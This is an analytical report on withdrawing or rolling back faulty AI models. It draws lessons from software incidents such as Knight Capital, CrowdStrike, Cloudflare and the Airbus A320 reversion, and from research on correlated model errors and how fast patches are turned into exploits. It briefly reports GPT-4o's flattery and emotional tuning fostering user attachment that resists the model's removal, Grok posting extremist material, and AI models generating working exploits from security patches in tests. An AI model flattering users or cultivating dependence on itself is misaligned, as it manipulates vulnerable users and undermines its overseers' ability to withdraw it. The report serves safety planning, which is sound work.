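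Users may also be attached to a model because of its fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI had partly rolled back GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. If a model pleases people too much, the users most affected may fight hardest to keep it. Withdrawing it from willing users first would then leave the most vulnerable users exposed the longest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises a related concern, that developers need to control a model's behavior before large numbers of people become attached to it.

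A developer could learn much more by running an experiment during a planned retirement. It could randomly give some users a week's notice and others a month's, offer some an archive, and survey all of them before and afterwards. The results would be useful in an emergency, when there is no time to run a trial.

### Learning a new model's mistakes

People who feel no attachment to a model still adapt to it. They learn which tasks it gets wrong and check its answers on them more carefully. When the model changes, that knowledge goes out of date.

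*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested the effect of changing a model with a simple game. In each of 150 rounds, a worker labeled an object with advice from an AI system called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. The worker could accept the advice or pay for the correct answer. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. The team did better if the new version made its errors where the worker already expected them. It did worse than before if the new version made mistakes on objects the old one had labeled correctly, even though the advice was more accurate overall.

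For example, suppose the old version makes 20 mistakes in 100 tasks, and the worker has learned to recognize and check all 20 cases, so the team makes no mistakes. The new version makes only 15 mistakes, but 10 of them are on tasks the old version got right. The worker accepts those 10 wrong answers and wastes time checking the 15 old cases that the new version gets right.

Adjusting to a model's weaknesses is harder after a rollback than after an ordinary upgrade, because the fallback is often less accurate as well as different. Long-time users may remember the earlier version's weaknesses, but people who joined after the upgrade have never seen them. A staggered rollback adds to the difficulty if it assigns each request to a version at random, because users then can't learn the weaknesses of either one. Keeping each account on one version until its turn to move avoids this.

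The 2019 paper also proposed a partial remedy, which is to train an update with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old version did not make. This somewhat reduces overall accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried adjusting the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely. Both projects used classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A chatbot's mistakes are much harder to list, so this training would be harder to apply to chatbots.

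Software also depends on how a model behaves. Programmers adjust prompts until a particular version gives answers in the right form, and another version may respond to the same prompts differently. They can test for this only if both versions are available. OpenAI offered programmers the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", and updated the model behind that name over time. In March 2025 it said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model with fixed weights. When it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on February 17, 2026, the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024, as Yiwen Wu points out. Programmers who had tuned their products to the later GPT-4o therefore had no exact copy to switch to.

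According to research on ordinary web services that Wu also reviews, providers should warn customers that a feature will go away, describe the alternatives, and only then remove it. In an emergency there is no time for the warning, but a developer can name its fallback model months in advance. Customers could then run their own tests on it before they need it.

### Fallback models with the same faults

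Switching models helps only if the fallback doesn't have the same fault. Studies of shared errors give some idea of how likely a shared fault is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Leaving out the other questions is important because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being correct. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate.

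Because the errors of accurate models are correlated, the fallback that can best replace a strong model is also more likely to share its mistakes. A weaker model from another developer may share fewer of them but will make more of its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, so on about 14% of them the wrong answers outvoted the right one.

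*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Agreement this close may mean that the answer key is wrong on some of these questions.

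Errors on exam questions are an imperfect guide to safety faults. Two models could misread the same statute and still respond very differently to a jailbreak or a person in distress. But versions within one family often share weights, training data and filters, which could cause both kinds of fault. So could the way their developer rewards good answers in training. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 shutdown, other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities, so the overlap in that case extended beyond one family.

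A fast rollback is harder to justify when the fallback may share the fault, just as it is when the fault itself is in doubt. In the earlier worked example, an 80% chance that the fallback has the same fault to the same degree would raise the break-even from 95,000 to 475,000 lost sessions per serious harm. It can therefore be worth delaying the rollback by an hour to test the fallback for the fault, unless the developer can shut the model down in the meantime.

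Moving everyone to one fallback also creates a common cause of failure. Suppose a service divides its users equally among three models, and each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that all users are affected at once is one in a million, compared with one in a hundred if everyone uses the same model. The expected number of affected users is the same, so the concentration matters only if a failure that hits everyone does more than three times the damage of one that hits a third. This is plausible for hospitals, which can send patients to a nearby hospital when their own system fails, but not when every hospital's system fails at once.

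*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* gives another example, from financial markets. In its model, AI use at first makes prices more accurate because traders are better informed. As more traders adopt AI, their errors become more alike, and the market eventually gets worse. Cheng, one of the economists who studied the ChatGPT outages, told Lee that if everyone relied on one tool there would "only be one voice in the market".

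A developer can limit the concentration of users on one model by dividing them between two fallback models, preferably with different base weights. The developer would then have to test and run two models when staff and machines may both be short. A staggered rollback also spreads users across versions, but only until it finishes, and one of those versions is the faulty one.

### Keeping a second provider ready

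Customers can protect themselves by arranging access to another company's model. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools, so an outage of one should not shut down the market. The drop in trading during the 2023 outages suggests many investors did not switch in time, though fewer alternatives existed then.

Wenbin Wu's registry lists 838 hours of disruptions to Anthropic's services for developers and 887 hours to OpenAI's over almost 22 months, or a little over 5% of the time for each company. If the disruptions were independent, a customer using both companies would have had trouble with both at once for only about 47 hours. Many of the disruptions were partial, so a customer using only one company would often still have had some service.

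Outages at different AI companies are not fully independent. Among the few disruptions for which companies gave a cause, 27% came from a cloud provider or other upstream service, which several AI companies may share. Another 19% came from overload, which could spread if one company's customers all move to another. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). A second product from the same company offers even less protection as a backup. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed together in July.

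Before customers can switch to a second provider where they already have an account, they also need prompts that work on the other model, permission to send it confidential data, and a usage limit high enough for the full workload. A count of companies that pay for two AI services would therefore overstate how many could switch within an hour. Developers should be cautious about assuming that their customers have an alternative, especially small businesses and individuals. Those who do switch may find the same fault in the competitor's model, without the original developer's safeguards or records to catch it.

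## Incident reports from other large software fleets

Outside AI, companies that run the same program on a large group of machines, called a software fleet, often change the whole fleet within seconds. When such a change has gone badly wrong, the companies or their regulators have sometimes published detailed accounts of the faulty change and the hurried attempt to reverse it.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

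Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. Meanwhile, its staff attempted a rollback that made the fault worse. According to the US stock-market regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the fault came from a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had done some of this work until 2003, when Knight stopped using it but left it on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that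 had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged installation did not expose the mistake because the flag was not used until August 1, when the New York Stock Exchange launched the trading program that the new code was for. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending new orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In all, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

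This was a costly case of version skew, because the same flag started one function on the new version and a different one on the old. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router continued to trade, and at one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight, because flagged orders kept arriving and the seven servers began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the loss it caused.

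Knight reversed the change to its servers, which is a sensible first reaction to a new fault, but the orders reaching them still carried the flag. The old code had sat on the servers for years without causing trouble, but it was harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. An AI developer could do something similar. Suppose a new model has a setting that makes agents ask before they delete files, and the previous model ignores that setting. Customers who turned it on and then relaxed their other precautions would be in more danger after a rollback than before the launch.

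Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, even without finding the cause. The SEC faulted the company for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to do that. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, but the router had none. xAI handled containment better in 2025, when it froze Grok's public account before it knew why the bot was posting extremist material.

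### Failures that occur only between versions

Version skew causes many failures in systems that spread their work across machines. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 failures that occurred only during an upgrade, from eight widely used open-source systems, mostly for storing and processing data. In 63% of the cases, two versions of the same software handled the data that passed between them in incompatible ways. For example, an old version of Mesos, a program that shares out work among machines, saved its state without an ID number that the new version required, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine.

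These failures tend to be severe. Of the 123 failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Among the 112 whose reports named the software version, developers caught only 42 before release.

About 60% of the incompatibilities in the study involved stored data, and these can cause a failure whether machines are upgraded together or in turn. The other 40% involved messages between machines, and these cause trouble only in a staggered, or rolling, upgrade, where old and new versions have to communicate. In one such case, machines running an old version of the database Cassandra got stuck on messages from upgraded machines until the whole cluster stopped working. An operator can avoid this by stopping every machine and restarting them all on the new version, but this interrupts service.

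Instances of a chatbot mostly work alone, so incompatible messages are probably a smaller problem for them than for a database. Stored data is a larger concern, because after a rollback the earlier version has to continue from saved conversations, memory notes and half-finished agent tasks that the later version wrote. Programmers usually design a new version to read the old one's data, but they couldn't have designed the old version to read formats that came later, so rolling back can be harder than upgrading.

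Rolling back also does not repair damaged data. Twenty of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data, and Zhang and colleagues mention a 2014 upgrade at the file-storage company Dropbox that took about two days to fully recover from. An AI developer in the same position would need to find and check what the faulty model had saved, whether it had moved users back all at once or in stages.

Operators could find most of these failures in advance with few resources. All but 14 could occur between consecutive versions, none required more than three machines, and close to 90% occurred every time their conditions were met. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that reuses a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. Researchers at Purdue University have continued this work with a newer tool, which *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) applies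 to data-format faults in storage systems. An AI developer could similarly rehearse a rollback on a few machines before each launch, using copies of real saved sessions.

The study does not show how often rollbacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues searched bug reports for the word "upgrade", and they acknowledge that users who solved a problem by rolling back may never have reported it. The sample therefore probably leaves out many successful rollbacks.

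### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

The company released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out "rapid response content", small files of patterns for spotting new kinds of attack, without stages. The faulty update was one of these files, and staying a version behind did not protect customers from it if that version was 7.11 or later.

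Customers of AI companies have a similar blind spot, because pinning a model ID does not pin the safety classifiers around the model. If the developer releases new models in stages but classifier changes all at once, the classifier changes may be the more likely cause of a sudden failure.

The new file checked 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, and looking for the missing one crashed the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because the four earlier files of the same type accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the program never had to look it up. Those files had all worked, which was part of CrowdStrike's reason for trusting the new one.

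Reversing the update everywhere at once was the right decision, since it protected every computer that connected after 05:27. It did much less for the machines that the synchronized release had already crashed. They had saved the faulty file to disk, and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in Windows startup, so a machine could crash again before it could download the correction. On July 29, ten days later, the number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

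CrowdStrike has since introduced staging for these files. A new file goes to a canary group and then to a series of larger "rings". After each step, the company waits through a "bake-in time" while it collects data on how the machines are running, and it rolls the file back if it detects a problem. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. Staging suits this fault because a crashing computer is easy to notice, so even a small first ring would have revealed it. However, customers who receive a file last also wait longest for protection from a new attack.

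### Google Cloud's off switch

On June 12, 2025, many of Google's cloud services failed worldwide because of a change to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a feature to the program region by region on May 29. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet, so the staged rollout never tested the code.

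At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy of that kind, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

As with Knight Capital, the staged release had given false reassurance. A stage is informative only if its machines do the same work during the stage that they will have to do later. An AI developer that moves 5% of its users to a fallback model overnight may learn nothing about long agent sessions if the customers who run them are in another region or start work in the morning.

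Google had built an off switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new feature. Engineers knew the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and had applied it everywhere within 40. This was a fast synchronized withdrawal of one feature, and no one had to restore an older version of the whole program. Even so, engineers needed half an hour after finding the cause to use a switch that already existed.

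Smaller regions began to recover first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Google had not made them wait random intervals before trying again. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the load to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google was right to switch off the faulty feature everywhere at once, but the simultaneous restarts prolonged the outage. An AI developer can likewise shut off a faulty version immediately and move users to the fallback gradually.

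A more recent outage shows how hard it is to keep enough spare capacity on the fallback. On October 20, 2026, one of Google's British data centers lost power, and customers' systems automatically moved to neighboring zones. According to Google Cloud (2026), the sudden demand saturated those zones, and some of the moves failed. When power returned, engineers readmitted traffic gradually.

One of Google's remedies after the 2025 outage was to distribute policy data in stages, even when the business needs it to be consistent everywhere almost immediately. Google also promised to keep its monitoring and communication running during an outage. Its status page had depended on the systems that failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

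### Cloudflare's urgent fix

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On December 5, 2025, it was rushing to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, when one of its changes caused a 25-minute outage. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

Cloudflare (2025) describes a failure that occurred while the company was gradually introducing a protective change, which made its network inspect a larger part of each incoming request. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This second change triggered an old bug in one version of Cloudflare's software, and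 websites that relied on that version together with a standard set of security rules began to return errors.

The urgent fix for the React vulnerability therefore did not cause the outage. Cloudflare turned off the testing tool everywhere in seconds, but it could have taken a day without harming customers. In an emergency, engineers make many small supporting changes, and they can easily rush all of them when only one or two are urgent. A developer withdrawing an AI model might similarly adjust its monitoring, routing rules and usage limits on the same evening. It could safely make most of those changes in steps, even if it withdraws the model at once.

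The engineers had also followed the standard procedure for a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Cloudflare had used it several times before, but never on a rule of this type, and doing so exposed an error that had been in the code for years. Because an emergency switch is also software, a developer can't assume that a switch it has tested on one model or feature will work on the next.

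The timeline also shows where the 25 minutes went.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Cloudflare sends out the change |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network, and service returns |

Fast distribution spread the fault in one minute and allowed its removal just as quickly. Most of the outage passed between the alert and the decision to roll back. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing a repeat, says that the company's security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. AI developers risk a similar circular dependency if their engineers diagnose faults or operate the service with the same model they are withdrawing.

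Cloudflare had suffered a similar but longer outage less than three weeks before. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change in database permissions that led to a faulty file for the company's bot detector. The file went out to the whole network and disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. In both cases, Cloudflare had staged its software releases but not its settings and data. After the November outage, the company planned to stage those too, but it had not finished when the December outage occurred. It concluded that changing the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

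Cloudflare completed the work in 2026. Most settings changes now go out in steps, through a system that monitors for errors and automatically reverses any change that causes them. Some services run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first. Cloudflare also created backup ways to access 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practiced using them in a drill on April 7, 2026.

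Cloudflare also decided in advance what each service should do when it receives data it cannot use. Where possible, the service keeps using the last version that worked. Otherwise it either "fails open", running without the broken component, or "fails closed", refusing requests until someone repairs it. The bot detector now fails open, since a website owner would usually rather admit some bots than lose every visitor.

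That choice is harder for an AI model's safety filter, because failing open would mean answering without the filter. On February 27, 2026, a change to a filtering service shared by all of Google's Gemini models reduced the service's capacity. According to Google Cloud, customers who used the models through its Vertex platform got errors for nearly two hours, until engineers rolled the change back and added capacity. The filter seems to have failed closed, which is probably right for a model that could give dangerous help. But moving customers to another Gemini model would not have restored service, because all the models shared the filter. A developer that adds a temporary emergency filter should therefore test what happens to its fallback models when the filter breaks.

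### The Airbus A320 software reversion

In November 2025, Airbus and its regulators ordered around 6,000 aircraft back to an earlier version of their flight-control software, a figure from ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). Of these incidents, this is the closest match to an AI safety rollback, because the software was working normally for almost everyone but might still have been dangerous.

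An A320 operated by JetBlue briefly pitched downward without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus found that L104, a version of the software for the elevator and aileron computer, was vulnerable to intense solar radiation when it ran on a certain type of hardware. In the worst case, the aircraft could move violently enough to exceed its structural limits. Airbus also found that earlier software for the same hardware did not have the fault. In its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), issued on November 28, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

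The European regulator, EASA, made the instruction legally binding the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers after 23:59 UTC on November 29 until a technician had replaced or modified their computers. The deadline was about 32 hours after Airbus signed its alert. EASA skipped its usual full consultation.

Within that deadline, airlines did the work one aircraft at a time. Airbus estimated three hours of labor for each. On newer aircraft, technicians could load the old software between flights, but ch-aviation (2025) reported that older ones needed different hardware. Each aircraft has two of these computers. Where technicians could load the software directly, Airbus had them finish the first computer and check its version number before starting the second. The regulators never grounded the whole type, so aircraft without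 the faulty combination could keep flying, and each of the others could return to service as soon as it was ready. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which only about 550 needed work.

The deadline limited the total exposure, and the work before it was staggered so that airlines could keep flying. An AI developer could do the same. It could announce internally that no instance of the faulty version will answer requests after a certain hour, then move each user at the next natural break, such as the start of a new conversation. At the deadline, it would cut off anyone still using the faulty version. Most people would then avoid a change of model in the middle of a task, and a slow partner cloud could not keep the faulty version running indefinitely.

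EASA also made one exception, which let an airline fly an unmodified aircraft up to three times, without passengers, to reach a place where technicians could do the work. Something similar might suit AI agents partway through a long job. After the deadline, the developer could let an agent on the faulty version take a few more steps to save its work, without access to the internet or to tools that can change anything else.

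Airbus and EASA acted before they had complete information. Airbus revised its alert twice by the end of November 29, in part to clarify which aircraft were affected. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency version EASA had issued about seven months earlier. It still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but accepts later computers that don't have the fault, so airlines can upgrade again without waiting for a repaired L104. It also requires airlines to update the flight manual, much as an AI developer might need to tell users how a fallback model behaves differently.

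The comparison fails for faults that people can exploit. The risk from solar radiation fell as technicians finished each aircraft, because the radiation was no more likely to hit the aircraft still waiting. Attackers, however, seek out the remaining instances and may keep an old conversation open for as long as the developer permits. The deadline for such a fault has to be much shorter than 32 hours, and an exception for unfinished work could leave the attacker a way in.

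### How far the evidence applies to AI models

The operators in all five cases tried to get back to an earlier state, with very different results.

| Incident | What the operator went back to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Servers with a function unused for nine years | The fault spread from one server to eight |
| CrowdStrike | The content in use before that morning's update | New crashes stopped, but crashed machines stayed down |
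| Google Cloud | The service without a two-week-old feature | Regions recovered, though one suffered an overload |
| Cloudflare | Settings from less than half an hour earlier | Service returned within a minute |
| Airbus A320 | The previous version of the flight software | Aircraft returned to service one by one |

Knight's attempt was the only one that made things worse, and it revived by far the oldest code. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the systems around a version change more the longer it is out of use. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, the earlier version had been in full service only a few days before. A developer that has to go back a year is in a worse position, unless it has kept the older model running. Claude Opus 4.8 was still serving customers when it took over from Fable 5, so Anthropic did not have to revive it. Keeping a small share of everyday traffic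 on the intended fallback would reveal incompatibilities before an emergency.

The remedies that CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare adopted all slow down new changes, which suits a launch better than the withdrawal of a faulty version. A developer that copied Cloudflare's automatic staging for every change, including emergency withdrawals, would delay the removal of a faulty model. The A320 case, in which the regulator allowed little more than a day, is the better guide for withdrawals.

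Automatic reversal also works only for faults that machines can detect. Cloudflare's alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the faulty change, and Google's engineers were investigating within two. Zhang and colleagues found that 70% of upgrade failures had obvious symptoms, such as crashes. But a sycophantic model still answers every request on time and without errors, and OpenAI needed about three days to be sure that GPT-4o had a problem. The staging systems would stop a rollback to a model that crashes, but not one to a model with the same safety fault.

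AI developers have a large advantage over CrowdStrike and Airbus because they can replace a model instance on their own machines without waiting for it to restart or for a technician to visit. This advantage is smaller on partner clouds, and it does not extend to software that customers have to update on their own computers, such as a coding assistant. Replacing an instance also does not undo what the model has already done. If an agent sent emails or changed files before the rollback, someone has to find and correct those actions separately.

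These reports can't be used to estimate the chance of an outage, which the earlier worked example set at 2%, because companies publish investigations of changes that fail but rarely write about changes that reach every server in seconds and work. Cloudflare's customers, for example, routinely change their own settings this way. An AI developer could get a better estimate by counting all of its own rollbacks and emergency changes and recording how many caused an interruption.

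## Measurements of patching and the practice of coordinated disclosure

A developer that rolls back a model in stages gives attackers extra hours to exploit the fault. Nobody has published measurements of how attackers use those hours on an AI model, but security engineers have studied a similar problem in ordinary software for two decades. When a company releases a security patch, attackers can use it to find the original flaw, then break into computers that don't have the patch yet. How much they gain depends on how long the patch takes to reach everyone and how long they take to learn from it.

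### How long patches take to arrive

*Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) analyzed Windows Update records covering about 300 million computers. Each computer with automatic updates checked Microsoft's servers for new patches every 18 to 22 hours, at random intervals that spread out the load. Over three days in January 2006, 117 million internet addresses contacted the servers on the first day, 22 million new ones on the second and 11 million on the third. Almost 80% of the addresses had checked in within a day. When Microsoft released a security patch during those three days, the share of users who still needed it fell below 20% within two days.

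Automatic updating accounted for most of the difference in patching rates. In 2004, when people still updated Windows mainly by hand, Gkantsidis and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of users who downloaded a major update already had the latest patches, and about 60% were still running the original 2001 release.

The 80% figure is somewhat too high because it leaves out any computer that stayed off for all three days. Only about 20% of the computers were always online, so even a system that patched instantly would have had to wait for owners to switch on the rest.

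Companies patch more slowly than home users because they want to test a change before it reaches their staff. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices, and it forces the remaining ones to restart only on day 11, according to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026). This is fast for a business, as the credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).

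### The advantage of getting the patch first

Two years after the Windows Update measurements, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues argued in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that staggered distribution is itself a security hole. They built software that compared a program before and after a patch and automatically produced an input that exploited the flaw. It worked on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Since Windows Update took about a day to reach 80% of addresses, an attacker among the first to receive a patch would have had hours to attack computers still waiting for it. An attacker with a working exploit can compromise most vulnerable machines in minutes, as earlier computer worms had done.

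Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called this overstated. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit, and some of theirs at first only crashed or froze the program. A criminal who wants control of a machine has to do much more, and the software could in some cases automate one step of that work. Brumley and colleagues had acknowledged that their method would not work on every flaw, but thought defenders should assume attackers are capable. AI has since automated much of the work their software left to people.

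They suggested three remedies. In one, a vendor could disguise a patch by changing many unrelated lines of code, though a better comparison tool might still isolate the fix. In another, users' computers could pass the patch to one another to speed up distribution, though perhaps not enough to beat an attacker who needs only minutes.

The most promising remedy is to encrypt the patch. The vendor sends it out over hours or days, and nobody can read or install it without a key. Once most computers have a copy, the vendor broadcasts the key, which is small enough to reach all of them almost simultaneously even if the patch is large.

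This has two drawbacks. Computers that are offline when the vendor releases the key remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch before those computers come back online. Everyone also waits longer for protection. If a few attackers already know the flaw, the vendor is withholding a finished fix from people under attack.

An AI developer could separate distribution from activation in the same way. It would load the fallback model or a new safety classifier onto every platform, in any order, without sending users to it. When every platform was ready, the developer would switch them all at once. This requires little extra hardware for a classifier, but for a fallback model the developer needs enough spare machines to run both models for a while.

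In the earlier worked example, a faulty model that causes 50 serious harms a day would cause 25 during 12 hours of quiet preparation and none after an instantaneous switch. A steady rollback over 24 hours would do the same harm to ordinary users, but it would also give attackers up to a day's warning while some instances are still available. If attackers are already using the fault, quiet preparation no longer has the advantage of keeping it from them, and the developer should immediately block whatever it can.

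### How quickly attackers act now

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day by 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks started before the patch came out.

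The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch, because a few flaws exploited long before anyone noticed can pull it down. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is −7 days. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never used. Greig (2026) reports that, by Google's count, people disclosed 5,045 software vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. At January's rate, eight months would bring more than 40,000 disclosures, and attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in that period. Attackers may not use every flaw that a developer reveals, though they are more likely to use one in a model that millions of people use.

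The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). An organization that takes the median 87 days to patch an exploited flaw will usually finish long after attacks have begun.

AI did not cause most of this change. The average had already fallen below zero by 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. AI seems to have mattered more in 2026. The 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months exceeded the 127 in all of 2025, and Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly weaponizing high-risk flaws, not to a flood of previously unknown ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends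 in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In November 2026 Google uncovered an AI tool built to analyze security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026).

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether several Claude models could turn 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so attackers can see a fix before users receive it. For these fixes, the median delay was 19 days.

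Windows patches are harder to turn into exploits because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still turned 8 of 21 Windows patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. By comparison, in Mandiant's 2020 study of 25 exploited flaws, attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

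These experiments measure only part of an attack. A criminal also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the computer, and the Firefox tests used one component of the browser on its own. But writing the exploit used to require scarce experts, which is why companies could safely take weeks to release a patch in stages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that staged releases lasting several weeks are no longer safe.

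If attackers already know the fault, a staged rollback at least protects the users who move first, provided that attackers can't choose which version they reach. Otherwise, the first stage may reveal the fault to them. In both cases, the evidence from patching gives little support for a long series of stages when attackers can exploit the fault.

### Fixed patch days

Microsoft releases most Windows security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. It adopted the monthly schedule in 2003 so that administrators could plan their testing and restarts. For the most critical flaws, or ones that attackers are already using, it issues an "out-of-band" update without waiting for the next Patch Tuesday. It can install some fixes without a restart, which it calls hotpatching.

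A fixed schedule synchronizes the publication of patches, but each organization still decides when to install them. Attackers plan around the same calendar, and some administrators call the day after Patch Tuesday "Exploit Wednesday". The schedule also delays finished fixes. Patch Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a fix that is ready at a random time waits about two weeks on average. The wait adds little risk if nobody else knows about the flaw, but it becomes harder to justify as AI helps more people find flaws independently. Mozilla recently began issuing Firefox's small updates about once a week instead of once a month.

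An AI developer could make routine changes to prompts and safety classifiers on a fixed day each week. Customers would know when to run their tests and could more easily trace a sudden change in quality to its cause. The schedule would also help conceal security fixes, because outsiders would see another weekly update and couldn't tell which part of it was urgent. A rollback outside the schedule would still attract attention, but the developer would have to accept that rather than leave a dangerous model running until the next scheduled update.

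### Going back can reopen an old hole

Microsoft uses a system called Known Issue Rollback, which it described publicly in 2021, to undo faulty changes to Windows. When its programmers fix a bug, they keep the old code beside the new code, and a setting determines which runs. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft changes the setting over the internet, and computers return to the old code without uninstalling the rest of the update. The change can take up to 24 hours to reach home computers. On computers that a company manages, an administrator has to apply it.

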